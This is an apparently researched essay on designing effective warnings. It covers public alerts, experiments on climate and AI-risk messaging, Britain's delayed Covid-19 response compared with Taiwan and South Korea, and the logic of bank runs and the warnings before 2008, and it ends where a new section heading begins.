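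A warning should name its source, the place at risk, the action people must take and the deadline for taking it. Each missing item gives people another reason to check elsewhere. Space can be limited, as on American mobile phones, where an emergency alert could hold only 90 characters until December 2019 and can now hold 360 on newer networks. People will check a warning with someone else, and will keep checking if two official sources disagree. Officials should therefore repeat the same warning through several channels and make sure that doctors, employers and local broadcasters have it before the public starts calling them.

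Lindell and Perry's evidence comes mainly from interviews and surveys after floods, hurricanes and similar emergencies, so it depends on what people remember. But it concerns real protective action, unlike most of the laboratory work.

Checking a warning by looking around works badly for an exponential threat. Someone who hears a flood warning can look at the river, but someone who hears an early epidemic warning sees healthy neighbours going to work and concludes that it is a false alarm. The neighbours draw the same conclusion from one another. This is another reason for an early warning to say when the harm will become visible, though no experiment seems to have tested such a sentence.

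### Why officials should worry less about panic

Officials sometimes soften or delay a warning because they expect people to panic. Sociologists use "panic" narrowly, for flight so selfish or thoughtless that people ignore everyone around them and often put themselves in more danger, so running out of a burning building isn't panic in this sense.

Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying disasters in the 1950s, concluded that panic in this sense was very rare, and later researchers have mostly agreed. After a 1977 fire killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a Kentucky nightclub, Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements to the police. He found that people mostly stayed with their families and friends, and many helped others. John Drury and colleagues found the same when they collected accounts of the 2005 London bombings. Survivors may prefer to remember their own behaviour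 as decent, but bystanders and rescuers tell similar stories.

People do sometimes panic. Quarantelli found that panic was most likely when people thought they were about to be trapped, felt powerless to escape and felt that nobody would help them. Witte expects denial in similar conditions, when people are afraid and see nothing useful to do. An official who withholds a warning to prevent panic makes these conditions more likely, because people who learn of the danger late have fewer ways to escape.

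When British shops ran short in March 2020, the market research firm Kantar found that only 3 percent of people buying dried pasta had bought extraordinary amounts. Most of the shortage came from large numbers of people buying a little more than usual. Officials can reduce such shortages by staggering or limiting purchases, without hiding the threat. Bank runs are a harder case because a warning can cause the failure it describes.

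Officials have done harm by withholding or softening warnings for fear of causing panic. In March 2011 Japanese officials did not publish computer forecasts of where radiation from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant would drift. Some people who had fled the town of Namie spent several days in a district in the path of the radiation. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, later said that the government had been afraid of causing panic. In early February 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu. In March he told Woodward that he liked to play it down because "I don't want to create a panic."

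Fear of panic may also be an excuse for officials who have other reasons to stay quiet. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argue that people in authority are too quick to expect the public to panic, and sometimes panic themselves.

### The best climate message depends on the goal

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment comparing messages directly. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or messages proposed by behavioural scientists, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and their willingness to share a climate fact on social media.

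Finally, participants could do the dull task of searching through pages of numbers for particular combinations. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a tree. This was the only one of the four measures that required any effort from participants. It is still a modest form of action, but the researchers planted 333,333 trees as a result.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Gain over the control group | The same message's effect on tree planting |
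|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making its effects feel close in time and place | 2.3 percent | Fewer trees |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 percent | Fewer trees |
| Willingness to share information | "Doom and gloom" about the consequences | 12.1 percent | Fewer trees |
| Tree planting | None | None | |

The best message on each of the first three measures reduced the work people did on the fourth, tree planting. Fatigue may be one reason, since the messages that reduced tree planting also took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, five of the other messages increased tree planting, including one about the scientific consensus, but some of the negative effects remained. The researchers suggest that making the consequences more vivid may also have made planting a few trees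 feel pointless.

The "doom and gloom" message was widely shared, but it reduced support for climate policies among people who had been sceptical or unsure about climate change, and these are often the people a campaign most needs to persuade. A campaign that measured only shares would have missed this effect. A warning that spreads quickly may leave some of the people it reaches less willing to act.

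The gains in belief and policy support were also small. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, so there was little room for improvement. In a related study, neither academics nor members of the public predicted the effects on tree planting better than they would have by assuming that no message would have any effect. People who write warnings should therefore be wary of their own sense of what will move an audience, and if they want people to act, they need to test whether the message changes what people do.

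### Experiments on warnings about AI

Experiments on warnings about AI are newer and smaller. Their clearest result is that a single talk or text can change what people say they believe, at least on the same day.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the talk, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

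Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. People who knew little about the subject changed most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of the experts lowered theirs.

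The survey had no control group, so any change in answers could have come from the arguments, from being asked twice, or from a wish to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of the 180 people present are missing from the results. Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, which shows little because nearly everyone already agreed. Nobody checked whether the audience did anything afterwards.

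Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. Some of their participants, Americans on the research platform Prolific, read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on answers to nearly every question.

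A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The evidence for both changes was strong. For example, the result on testing was about 37 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the group's views about humans losing control of AI had changed. As at Harvard, the analysis compared the same people before and after reading, with no control group for this packet.

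In Witte's terms, the loss of confidence in testing is worrying, because the packet made readers more alarmed about AI and more doubtful about one of the main ways to respond to it. If safety tests are weak, a warning has to say so, but it also needs to give readers something else to support, such as a limit on training or an independent inspector. Critics said Jacob Coxon's posts had the same gap, because they named no action.

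Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading false information or making biased decisions, but an experiment with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain found no such effect. In Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is better evidence than the two surveys above because it compared randomly assigned groups, although it measured only what people said soon after reading headlines. It does not show whether the two kinds of danger compete for newspaper space or lawmakers' time.

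It is less clear whether warnings of extinction move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings do not, and that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18. From each set, people chose the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

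This method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so all of them might have moved people strongly, or none. It also relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour, which are often wrong. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs, the most popular theme, might therefore produce few petitions.

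Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of such a threat. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. The fear experiments only partly support the explanation that people avoid thoughts of death. Among effects measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death still worked, but their average effect was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not.

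Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone but warns only about jobs will not prepare the public for that danger, and may lose people's trust when they notice the omission. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to independent audits, safety testing and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophes. They accept that it could lead only to age limits on chatbots.

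None of these four studies measured whether people acted, and none compared a warning about AI with and without an efficacy message. Given the fear research, that comparison is probably the most useful one to make next. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same warning, but add a specific request to one version, such as writing to a representative about a named bill. They could then count the letters each group sends.

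### A weak warning and a better one

Suppose that a new strain of flu reaches an imaginary city called Riverton, and that officials publish this:

> Health officials are closely monitoring the rapid spread of a dangerous new virus, which could have devastating consequences for the region. The public should remain vigilant. There is no need to panic.

It is frightening, but people cannot tell from it who is speaking, whether they are in danger, when or what to do. A better version would be longer:

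> This is a warning from the Riverton Health Department and the city's hospitals on Thursday 5 March. The new flu is spreading in Riverton. Our hospitals have 60 patients with it, up from 30 on Sunday, and the number is doubling every four to five days. At that rate our 960 beds will be full between 21 and 25 March, and we will have to turn away people of every age. What you do now will take about two weeks to help our hospitals, so please start by Saturday. Collect your free masks from any pharmacy tomorrow, and wear one in shops and on buses. Stay at home if you have a fever or a cough. Cities that did this in January halved their new cases within three weeks. You may not know anyone who is ill yet. That is normal at this stage and will change within about two weeks. You will hear the same advice today by text message, on local radio and from your doctor. We will publish new figures at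 6 p.m. on Monday.

The sentence about other cities has to be true. Officials who have no evidence from other cities should say what they expect the measures to achieve, and why. The table gives the reason for each change and the kind of evidence behind it.

| Change | Reason | What the evidence measured |
|---|---|---|
| Names the source, place, deadline and action | People look for missing details before they act (Lindell and Perry) | Reported action in real disasters |
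| Gives a doubling time and the dates when beds will be full | People underestimate growth less when they see doubling times | Estimates of growth |
| Says that people of every age are at risk | Severity together with personal risk persuades more than severity alone (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Attitudes, intentions and some behaviour |
| Asks for one errand tomorrow | Fear appeals work better for things people do once (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Attitudes, intentions and some behaviour |
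| Says that the measures worked elsewhere | Frightening messages work better with evidence that the action works (Bigsby and Albarracín) | Intentions and some behaviour |
| Explains why the city still looks normal | People check a warning against what they can see | Nothing directly; this is an inference |
| Announces the same advice through several channels | People check with a second source (Lindell and Perry) | Reported action in real disasters |
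| Drops "no need to panic" | Panic is rare, and the phrase gives people nothing to do | Behaviour in real disasters |

Riverton could also test whether the new version gets more people to act. On Thursday evening, officials could text each version to a random half of the city's phones, with a different collection code in each. Pharmacies could count how many people had used each code to collect masks by Friday night, and officials could send everyone the more effective version on Saturday morning. The test would take a day and a half, about a third of the doubling time.

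## Getting governments to act on warnings of an epidemic

Riverton's warning works only if someone has already bought the masks. Governments control most of the main measures against an epidemic, such as mass testing, border checks and school closures, and they usually hear of the danger before the public does. Often they understand the warning and still do nothing for weeks. An institution's failure to act on a warning it has received and understood is called the warning-response gap.

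In an interview with Joi (2026), *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?*, Nikki Ikani, who studies warnings at Leiden University and King's College London, said the first alert often comes from someone on the front line, such as a doctor who notices an odd cluster of cases. Officials soften it and bundle it with other information as they pass it up, so the person with the power to act receives it as one item among many. In her experience, failure usually comes from many small delays adding up.

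Small delays do serious harm when a threat is doubling. If infections double every four days and a warning passes through four offices that each take two days over it, the epidemic will be four times as large when the minister reads the warning as when the doctor wrote it, even though no single office held it for long.

Some delays come from how institutions work. Different offices hold different parts of the evidence, nobody is sure who has the authority to decide, or officials assure their superiors that everything is under control. Other delays come from incentives. A minister who closes schools faces angry parents the next morning, and everyone knows who is responsible. The harm from waiting comes later, and nobody can say which of the people who died would have lived if the minister had acted sooner.

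### What voters reward

American voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The paper compares federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties with how those counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. The president's party won more votes where the government spent more on relief, mostly payments to people after a disaster. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency training, had no detectable effect on the vote.

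Federal budgets followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, while the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, and by the 2004 election this had fallen to 5 cents.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following term by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7 of damage in one term, and about $15 over the long run after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. The long-run estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. It is also an average,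 so the next project might be worth less if the government has already paid for the most urgent ones.

Other researchers doubt that voters are indifferent. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Both findings could be right, because people may favour preparation when a survey asks about it but not notice it when it happens. Healy and Malhotra suggest that this is because the benefits are hard to see and may arrive after the president who paid for them has left office, and because voters cannot observe how bad a flood would have been without the new defences. Politicians who publicise their preparations might therefore earn more credit than the election results suggest.

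### Britain's lost month

Britain had a similar imbalance before Covid-19. Public Health England, the agency responsible for investigating outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million for 2019/20. The government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace, about 130 times as much. These figures come from *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on how ministers and officials made decisions, by its chair, Heather Hallett.

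The warning came early. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. According to Hallett's statement on the *Module 2 Report*, the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland knew that up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, and that the system for testing and tracing could not cope with a pandemic. Yet they did little to speed up, and Hallett calls February "a lost month". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. Neither that committee nor the Cabinet met during the February school holiday.

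Ministers relied partly on false reassurance. The inquiry found that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave the prime minister's office "unjustified" assurances that his department was coping, and that its most senior official, Chris Wormald, did not correct them (Markson, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, described "a pattern of being reassured that something was absolutely fine" and then discovering that it was not. Hancock denies misleading anyone and says that nobody raised the problem with him at the time, although Wormald recalls discussing it with him once. Colleagues began to doubt Hancock only in April, so his assurances do not fully explain the government's response in February.

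A wider belief that Britain was well prepared probably mattered more. Two exercises that the government ran in 2016, Alice and Cygnus, had shown that it was not. Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, and one resulting task was to study how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. But planners continued to expect influenza, which Ikani calls "misplaced confidence in the wrong model". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's earlier report on preparedness, *Module 1* (2024), ends its chapter on learning from experience with a section entitled "A lack of action".

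Information was scattered too. The modellers and behavioural scientists who advised SAGE worked in separate groups that at first had almost no contact. SAGE's first invitation to Wales went to an adviser whose job did not include health, and no representative of the Welsh government attended until 11 February. In Northern Ireland, nobody regularly turned SAGE's papers into advice for local ministers until 27 April. The group that eventually did this work had to wait for the health department's chief scientific adviser, who was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March.

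Scientists were also unsure what ministers would consider. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the inquiry that his group was "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail" because he did not know whether such measures were politically acceptable. Ministers were in turn waiting for their advisers, who had not studied a lockdown closely, and made no plans for one. Ministers told the public at the time that they were "following the science".

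This partly supports Johnson's former chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, who rejects the inquiry's account. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* quotes him as saying that experts "advised us to do almost nothing". Hallett accepts that government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised against early restrictions, so for part of those weeks the warning was too weak. By 13 March, ministers no longer had that excuse, because it was clear that there were several times more cases than the advisers had thought. Ministers issued advice on social distancing three days later and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

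One reason the government gave for waiting was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tolerate restrictions only for a limited time. Pagel recounts in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that hundreds of behavioural scientists objected immediately. Wood (2020) reports in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'* that some of the government's own advisers said the phenomenon did not exist. Hallett found that nobody was clearly accountable for the idea because several official teams were advising on behaviour.

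The argument for waiting would have been weak even if fatigue were real. Suppose infections double every four days before a lockdown and halve every 12 days during it. A four-day delay would double infections, and the lockdown would have to last 12 days longer to bring them back down. Each day a government waited to save the public's patience would therefore add three days of lockdown. Hallett similarly concludes that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. She also cites modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England.

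### The same delay in autumn

By September 2020, Britain had far more tests, better data and scientists who had studied lockdowns in detail. On 21 September SAGE put a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown with a fixed end date, on a list of measures for ministers to consider urgently. Johnson rejected it. England had just introduced a "rule of six" that limited the size of gatherings, and SAGE had warned that the rule was unlikely to work. According to a summary reposted in *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025), Johnson changed his mind repeatedly during September and October. The four-week lockdown he ordered began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice.

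Wales and Northern Ireland also moved too slowly or did too little. Welsh ministers received clear advice on 5 October that they needed tougher restrictions to protect hospitals. Six days later they asked for modelling of a two-week "firebreak", which began on 23 October. Northern Ireland's advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions, but its divided ministers chose four. The ministers then extended the restrictions by a week, let them lapse for a week and brought them back for two more weeks. Cases rose by 25 percent around the time of the lapse.

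Hallett calls this repetition "inexcusable". The strongest defence is that a short lockdown only postpones infections, which is worth little unless something better, such as a vaccine, is coming. In September several vaccines were in their final trials, but nobody knew whether any would work. But England locked down anyway after weeks of further growth in infections, so the delay did not spare people the harm that ministers were trying to avoid. Scientific uncertainty was much lower by September, so the main remaining explanation is that the harm from restrictions was immediate and visible.

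Scotland is the closest available comparison, because it faced the same virus and had access to the same scientists. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* credits Scotland's quick, strict local measures with slowing the growth of cases and avoiding a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Wales also tried local measures but had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December, so local measures alone cannot explain Scotland's result. The inquiry found that Scotland's measures were faster and stricter.

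Scotland also acted nationally. On 22 September, the day Johnson announced that pubs in England would have to close at 10 p.m., Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, announced a ban on visiting other households indoors. Other differences may have helped. Scotland had lifted its first lockdown more gradually than England, for example, but so had Wales. Scotland's advantage did not last. Late in the year, a more transmissible variant, Alpha, spread through all four nations. Their governments kept to plans to relax the rules over Christmas until 19 December, when they reversed course. Another lockdown followed in January.

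The governments did better in 2021. They used data rather than fixed dates to decide when to end restrictions, and they postponed the final steps when the Delta variant arrived. Waiting was easier to defend by then because ministers could announce each week that more people had been vaccinated.

### What Taiwan and South Korea had ready

Taiwan learned from its 2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a close relative of the Covid-19 virus. The outbreak was chaotic. It infected more than 300 people, and authorities in Taipei sealed one hospital with staff and patients inside. Taiwan then strengthened its communicable disease law and in 2004 set up a National Health Command Center, from which one commander could direct the work of several ministries. By January 2020 the government had stockpiled 44 million surgical masks and had 1,100 isolation rooms designed to keep air from escaping.

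On 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers before they got off. This was a cheap step that they could have stopped at any time. Costlier ones followed as the evidence grew:

- On 15 January the government made the new disease notifiable, so that doctors had to report it.
- On 20 January, the day before Taiwan confirmed its first case, it activated its epidemic command centre.
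- On 24 January it banned the export of masks.
- By 27 January it had linked travel records to health insurance records, so a doctor could see whether a patient had recently been in Wuhan.

Wang, Ng and Brook, writing in the medical journal JAMA in March 2020, counted at least 124 measures that Taiwan took against COVID-19 in about five weeks. Taiwan had no general lockdown that year and ended it with about 800 confirmed cases and seven deaths.

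South Korea learned from an outbreak of MERS in 2015. That May, a man who had returned from the Middle East visited several hospitals before doctors identified the disease. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, and the government at first refused to name the affected hospitals. The country then changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and investigators could trace contacts using phone-location and card-payment records. The new laws also required the government to publish where infected people had been.

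South Korea confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later, with four known cases, officials called in more than 20 medical companies, asked them to make a test and promised rapid approval. They approved the first test on 4 February, so laboratories were ready when a large outbreak began around a church in Daegu two weeks later. Daily new cases peaked at 909 on 29 February and fell below 100 by the middle of March, without a nationwide order to stay at home. Reuters reported that the country had tested more than 290,000 people within seven weeks of the meeting. British officials stopped routine testing of people outside hospitals on 12 March because they lacked the capacity.

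| | Taiwan | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case (2020) | 21 January | 20 January | 31 January |
| Important early step | Command centre activated, 20 January | First commercial test approved, 4 February | Public advised to avoid contact, 16 March |
| Confirmed deaths by the end of 2020 | 7 | About 900 | About 73,500 |
| Deaths per million people | 0.3 | 17 | 1,100 |

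Taiwan and South Korea both did worse later. Taiwan vaccinated slowly, and many of its older people were still unprotected when the Omicron variant arrived in 2022. By spring 2023 it had recorded about 19,000 deaths, or 800 per million. South Korea's total was about 700 per million and Britain's about 3,400. Countries count Covid-19 deaths differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Early action mostly delayed infections until vaccines and milder variants had made them less deadly.

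### Other explanations for their success

Geography alone does not explain the success of Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, but Great Britain is an island too. An island has an advantage only if its government controls arrivals before the virus is spreading inside, and Taiwan started on the first day. Taiwan also faced a higher risk than Britain, because hundreds of thousands of its people lived or worked in mainland China, and early modelling had ranked it among the places most likely to import cases.

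Recent experience is a better explanation, and it is compatible with the other one, since the outbreaks of 2003 and 2015 led to the new laws. They also got people used to wearing masks. But experience does not produce readiness by itself. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which created a national public health agency in response. Yet by the end of 2020 Canada had about 400 Covid-19 deaths per million, well below Britain's rate but more than 20 times South Korea's. In Britain, a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic found that the government was not making good use of its behavioural scientists, and Hallett found the same problem in the 2020 response. The government did not even act that autumn on its experience from the spring. When mpox spread in 2022, modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again working separately.

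Public trust matters, and Ikani calls it "the bedrock of any warning system". But trust is a less convincing explanation for South Korea's success, because the government had damaged its credibility by hiding the names of hospitals during the MERS outbreak. Publishing information in 2020 may have earned trust as much as it depended on it. A lack of trust also doesn't explain Britain's first delay, since most people complied when the government told them to stay at home.

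Differences in what the public will accept are harder to dismiss. South Korea's tracing exposed people's private lives, and after an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs in May 2020, many gay men feared it would reveal their sexuality. A British government might have failed to pass a law allowing such tracing, or decided not to try. Officials in Daegu were also lucky that they could get a membership list from the church at the centre of the outbreak there.

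Before anyone had heard of Covid-19, Taiwan had a command centre and masks, and South Korea had powers to approve tests and trace contacts. These were among the differences that mattered, and none required anyone to predict which virus would come next. They also shortened the debate in January, because officials could use powers they already had. Britain had to invent its test and trace service, its rules for a lockdown and much of its decision-making structure while the epidemic was growing.

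Politicians who make such preparations may get little of the credit. South Korea passed many of its reforms under President Park Geun-hye, but her opponents were in power by 2020. That April, with the first wave under control, the new ruling party won a landslide in parliamentary elections. Voters rewarded the politicians in office for a successful response, as Healy and Malhotra would predict.

### Preparation since 2025

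The British government has improved its plans but avoided the most binding reform. In January 2025 ministers declined to create an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, although Hallett had called this the most important recommendation of her first report (Markson 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The government ran a large national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, that autumn.

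The UK Government (2026) replied to Hallett's second report on 25 March 2026. It "broadly agrees" with her 19 recommendations and lists changes it has already made. Its crisis manual, updated in April 2025, now recommends that two Cabinet committees run the response to a major emergency, one for strategy and one for operations. For each catastrophic risk, officials have drafted a plan that sets out who decides what. Scientific advisers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will be able to observe SAGE from the start. The government refused to legally require assessments of the effect on children's rights, arguing that they could become a mechanical exercise.

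These changes clarify who has authority and bring together some of the scattered information, but they do less about incentives. The new committee structure is guidance that a prime minister can set aside, whereas Taiwan's and South Korea's powers were in law. None of the main improvements on the government's list sets in advance a level of infection at which ministers must act or explain why they have not. Hallett also wants governments to state their aims to their scientists from the outset, but this is one of the report's lessons, not a formal recommendation, so the government did not have to respond to it individually.

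The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025. Participating manufacturers would give the World Health Organization (WHO) rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Countries could not start signing it until they had settled an annex on sharing virus samples and the resulting benefits, which negotiators were due to present in May 2026. Separate changes to the International Health Regulations, in force since September 2025, allow the WHO to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than it could previously declare.

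Both texts should help warnings and supplies move between countries, but the gap between warning and response lies mostly within governments, where the WHO has little power. The agreement states that the organisation cannot order lockdowns or vaccination. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is outside the arrangement.

Bird flu is the clearest current test of whether governments will act on such warnings. The H5N1 virus has been spreading among American dairy cattle since 2024, and by early 2026 it had infected about 70 people in the United States, most of them through contact with animals. Nobody had found it spreading between people there. Ikani told Joi that the world was already forgetting the lessons of Covid-19, and a survey suggested that most Americans did not know about the risk. In May 2025 the US government cancelled an award of almost $600 million to the drug company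 Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, including one against H5N1.

Ikani worries most about cuts to surveillance, because they delay detection of the danger without reducing it. Anyone judging whether a government is ready for H5N1 can ask what it would do on the day another country reported the first cluster of human-to-human infections. A ready government could name the person in charge, the law that person would use, the laboratories that would make the tests and the first measure it would take that day.

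## Warning of a financial crisis without starting one

A public warning about a bank, unlike one about an epidemic, can cause the harm it predicts, because depositors who hear it may withdraw their money. Anyone who sees a financial crisis coming therefore has to consider the effects of a warning as well as its accuracy.

### Why depositors can be right to run

Economists usually explain bank runs with the model in Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (2000), which first appeared in 1983. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through an example with a very small bank.

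A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank, which lends it all out. Each dollar lent will bring back $2 after two years, but only $1 if the bank calls in the loan after one. About 25 depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and $1.81 to anyone who waits two years.

If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank calls in $32 of loans to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which is $1.81 for each of the 75 people who waited. If more people withdraw early, less is left for the rest.

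| People who withdraw early | Loans the bank must call in | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $72 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $73 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $90 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | All $100 | Nothing |

A depositor who expects up to 56 people to withdraw early should wait. One who expects 57 or more should withdraw too, because $1.28 now is better than what will be left. If everyone withdraws, the bank can pay 78 people in full and the other 22 get almost nothing. The bank in this example fails because depositors expect it to, even though it was sound and none of them panics or makes a mistake.

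Diamond points out that a newspaper story could start such a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect other people to act on it. It is enough that nearly everyone sees the story and believes that others have seen it. A private message to the bank's managers or its regulator does not have this effect.

Two remedies remove depositors' reason to run. The bank can announce that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask, which guarantees $1.81 to those who wait. In practice the number of people who need cash varies, so some would be refused money they needed. Deposit insurance also works, because a government can raise taxes to keep its promise, but insured depositors have little reason to care whether their bank is careful.

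### Warnings before 2008

Fear of unsettling markets shaped the reaction to one of the earliest warnings. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the US regulator of futures trading, published a paper asking whether privately traded derivatives needed more oversight. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the securities regulator objected publicly the same day. They argued that merely asking the question could cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal.

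That concern had some basis, since the law was unclear, but Congress could have settled the legal question and still regulated the market. Instead it suspended Born's power to act, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation. In 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, largely because of derivatives that insured other companies' debts.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, gave a more general warning. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe found in 2002 that banking crises tended to follow periods when credit and asset prices had both risen far above trend. The next year Borio and his colleague William White told central bankers at their annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that low inflation did not make a financial system safe. The argument had little effect on American policy.

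The best-known warning came at the same conference in August 2005, when the participants were celebrating Greenspan's career. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), described in *The Greenspan Era* (2005) how danger could build up unnoticed:

1. Fund managers earn much more when their returns are high and lose little when they are low.
2. The easiest way to raise returns without appearing to take risks is to take "tail" risks, which pay well in most years and very rarely cause a disaster. Insuring other people's debts is an example.
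3. Managers copy one another, because someone who loses money along with everyone else seldom loses their job.
4. Banks sell ordinary loans but keep the riskiest part of them, and depend on being able to sell assets quickly.
5. If the disaster comes, other institutions may doubt the banks and stop lending to them, just when everyone needs cash.

Rajan said that these changes might have created a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a catastrophic meltdown. He proposed that managers keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the assets they managed until a year after they left.

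Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005) that spreading risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient. As evidence he cited 2001–03, when share prices fell steeply and many companies defaulted, but lenders kept lending. He also doubted that rules on pay would work. When Congress tried to restrain executive pay in 1993, companies switched to stock options, which people later blamed for other abuses.

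Kohn's evidence was good, but it came mostly from a fall in share prices. Rajan had already asked in his speech whether such shocks were "in the right places" to test the system. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020), he explained how losses on shares differ from a loss of short-term funding. A pension fund whose shares lose a quarter of their value does not have to pay its pensioners any sooner. A company that borrows for a few weeks at a time must keep finding lenders, and if it cannot, it defaults and may bring down those it owes. Short-term lenders can therefore run, as bank depositors do.

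According to Chu's *Last laugh for the luddite*, the former treasury secretary Larry Summers was less polite than Kohn and dismissed the warning as "luddite". Rajan told the Yale interviewer that two central bankers and two private financiers discussed his talk over coffee. The financiers said the central bankers had to stop them, and the central bankers said the financiers could look after themselves.

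### Why the IMF missed the crisis

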